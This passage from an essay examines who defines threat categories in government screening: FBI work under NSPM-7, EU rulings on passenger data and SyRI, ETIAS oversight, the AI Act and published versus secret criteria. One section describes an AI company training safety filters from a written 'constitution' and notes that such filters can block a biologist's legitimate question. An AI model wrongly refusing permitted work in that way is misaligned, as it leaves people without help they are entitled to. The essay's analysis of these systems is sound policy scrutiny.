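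Bondi has since left office, but the work has grown. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* describes May 2026 records of an FBI "Joint Mission Center" for work under the memorandum, whose staff included 13 IRS employees. The Justice Department declined to comment to the outlet, but had earlier denied that its work under NSPM-7 infringes free speech.

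In June 2026, judges sentenced eight people over an armed confrontation at an immigration detention centre in Texas. The scholar Melinda Haas reports, in an article republished by Techdirt, that one received 100 years and that others who had never fired a weapon received decades under terrorism sentencing rules. Bondi's memo had told prosecutors to seek the terrorism enhancement wherever it applied. These defendants had a trial, but a group that the FBI lists and never charges does not get one, and NSPM-7 creates no right that the group could enforce in court.

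### The European ruling on passenger data

European courts have set limits on the criteria themselves. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send governments the booking details of passengers flying into or out of the EU. Police units compare these details with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", such as a combination of route and payment method that they associate with trafficking. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

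The EU Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022 but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the criteria must target people whom officials could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and that officials must consider circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. The first condition is a test of the definition, and the second would help the reporter in the border district because officials would have to take her press card into account.

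The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review, because such criteria are no longer pre-determined. The judges added that if a program is too opaque for anyone to explain a match, the officer can't properly review the match and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

A government could argue that the ban doesn't apply to a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because the model doesn't modify itself. But a frozen neural network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so the Court's reasoning about opacity would apply to both.

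The judges had figures showing why human review was necessary. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that automated checks had been wrong about at least five out of six of the people they identified, a precision of at most 17%. That figure includes database matches, so shared names or poor booking data may have caused some of the errors. The reviewers were also applying official criteria, so they would have counted harmless people who met those criteria as correct matches.

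### SyRI

The Hague District Court went further in February 2020, when it stopped the use of a Dutch fraud-detection system called SyRI. The law let agencies combine up to 17 kinds of data, including work, tax, benefits and housing data, to find addresses with a higher risk of fraud. Authorities had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim but objected that the government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators. Government lawyers said the system used a simple decision tree and didn't learn by itself, but the judges couldn't check this. People whom SyRI flagged had no general right to be told. The court concluded that the law lacked adequate safeguards and violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government didn't appeal.

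The state asked the judges to trust a definition they couldn't see, and they refused without needing to find that SyRI had flagged the wrong addresses. The ruling is therefore more useful against secret criteria than against bad criteria that are published. If the government had released a clear rule that counted every late form as fraud, a challenger would have needed a different argument.

### Who can object inside ETIAS

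Lawmakers divided the job in advance for ETIAS, the European travel authorisation scheme described earlier. The European Commission defines the risks, and a central unit writes the indicators. The unit is part of the border agency Frontex and must consult a screening board made up of national representatives and Europol, the EU's police agency. A separate board, with members from the EU's data-protection and fundamental-rights bodies, assesses the effect on people's rights. No one can be refused on the basis of an indicator alone, because a national official has to examine the application. Travellers who are refused can appeal.

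Both boards only advise, which is the arrangement's weak point. The central unit has to listen to them, but neither can veto an indicator. A traveller can appeal a refusal but may not learn which indicator led to it. In 2025 the EU scheduled the scheme's launch for the last quarter of 2026, followed by a transition period of at least six months, so there is no record yet of how often the unit follows the boards' advice.

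### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to its use. Threat categories fall into several parts of it.

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Exempt |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | Banned |
| Police assessments of a person's risk of offending that also use other evidence | High-risk |
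| Assessing whether someone entering the EU is a security risk | High-risk |
| Assessing eligibility for public benefits, including whether to reduce or reclaim them | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the high-risk category for credit scoring |

A European army could therefore use a system like Lavender without following the Act, although the laws of war would still apply. A welfare office that scores claimants would generally have to follow the Act, but a bank that scores customers to detect financial fraud mostly would not.

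The ban has applied since February 2025. Developers and users of high-risk systems were supposed to comply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. For AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, the deadline is the end of 2030 if they enter service before August 2027.

One of the high-risk rules directly concerns definitions, requiring developers to examine their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who took this seriously would have to ask whether a payroll is a good measure of who fights. But a developer can comply by writing a paragraph about the assumption, so the rule's effect will depend largely on whether regulators ask for evidence, such as a relabelled sample.

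The Act also doesn't treat rules written entirely by people as AI. The gang scorecard and the two-indicator memo would probably fall outside it until somebody trained a model on their results. This is an odd place to draw the line, since training the model wouldn't change the definition.

### When an AI company decides

Developers of general-purpose AI models also have to define threats, because they try to stop people from using the models for attacks. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

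The division makes sense because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in the same router. Anthropic therefore uses the customer's organisation as an indicator of intent. This can wrongly exclude a skilled volunteer who repairs open-source software but has no organisation to apply through, or admit a dishonest employee of an approved organisation.

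*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how such a definition can become training data. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, then had a language model generate examples of each and trained filters on them. The constitution allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Testing the filters on more examples of the same kind can measure whether they follow the constitution, but someone still has to judge whether the constitution forbids the right things.

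A company can revise its list of threat categories in days, far faster than Congress can amend a statute. It also sees misuse that no legislator would hear about. But if Anthropic's filter blocks a biologist's legitimate question, she had no vote in choosing the people who defined the categories. She can complain or switch to a competitor, which is a reasonable remedy only while competitors have different rules.

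### The dispute over secrecy

Officials have a serious argument for keeping criteria secret. If the ministry publishes its two-indicator rule, a bomb-maker can avoid the border district and buy an ordinary phone contract. The Dutch government made a similar argument about SyRI, and DWP withheld its description of the training data for its advances model for much the same reason.

How much publication helps offenders depends on which part of the system they can read and how easily they can change the indicators it uses. Fraudsters learn nothing useful from a statement that fraud requires deliberate deception. They learn more from a list of indicators, and most from the weights and the threshold. A courier can replace a prepaid phone in ten minutes, but someone who claims benefits while hiding a full-time job can't easily remove the employer's tax records.

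Suppose 100 people are preparing attacks, and the ministry's secret rule stops 500 people, including 60 of the attackers. The ministry then publishes the rule, and 20 of those 60 change their habits and get through. Reporters and aid workers also read the rule, explain why they match it, and persuade the ministry to exempt 300 harmless people.

| | Secret rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 60 | 40 |
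| Harmless people stopped | 440 | 140 |
| Precision for attackers | 12% | 22% |
| Recall for attackers | 60% | 40% |

Publication has made the category fairer but the border less safe. People will disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile, and the answer would be different if the system were missing shoplifters rather than attackers. The ministry could avoid some of the loss of safety by publishing the intended class and the kinds of people it excludes, while keeping its indicators confidential. An editor could then object that reporters are missing from the exclusions.

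Under the passenger-data ruling, officials don't have to show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must let her understand enough about how the system works to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must she unless state security is at stake. The AI Act makes a similar compromise by requiring police and border agencies to register high-risk systems, but in a section of the EU database that the public can't read.

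Independent reviewers with security clearance can do more than a judge, who sees only the cases that people bring. They could write hard test cases, check how the system classifies reporters, and have a sample of files relabelled, then publish the error rates without revealing the indicators. They would also see the files of people who don't know they have been classified.

But reviewers' independence depends on the terms of their appointment. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which published figures on the terrorist watchlist in January 2025, lost its quorum that month when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. Reviewers can also share the agency's blind spots. A retired intelligence officer may never have worked with an aid organization, and secrecy prevents him from asking someone who has.

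### Whether anyone should make the prediction

So far, the people who decide on categories have disagreed about what a category should contain or who may see it. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues question whether agencies should use some of these systems at all. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then make decisions about those people. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems, and argued that such systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, because of faults that are hard to remove by redesigning the model.

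One of these faults is a poor match between target and goal, and another concerns appeals. An agency buys a scoring system partly to save staff time, but a person can contest a score only if someone has the time to investigate and the power to reverse it. The agency can spend less time on appeals by making them less thorough, or provide proper ones and lose much of the time it saved. Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to bear the burden of showing that deployment isn't harmful, and they list questions that citizens and officials can ask them.

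One reply is that the alternative to a model is usually a person, who may be worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a model with New York judges and estimated that releasing defendants according to the model's predictions could cut missed court appearances by about 25% without jailing more people. New York law at the time required judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. The legislature had therefore named the outcome, and the court could observe it for every released defendant, but few threat categories have either advantage.

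A reader can also accept the argument and find that it doesn't cover a particular system. Deciding whether someone fights for an armed group now, or has already hidden a cash job, is a judgement about the present or the past. Predicting that this person will attack someone in three years is much closer to what Wang and colleagues oppose.

Their burden of proof would still be useful in both situations, but somebody has to enforce it. A court enforced it with SyRI after privacy groups sued over a law they could read. Scanlon had only a few minutes at a hearing to ask about the FBI's list, and Bondi could decline to answer.
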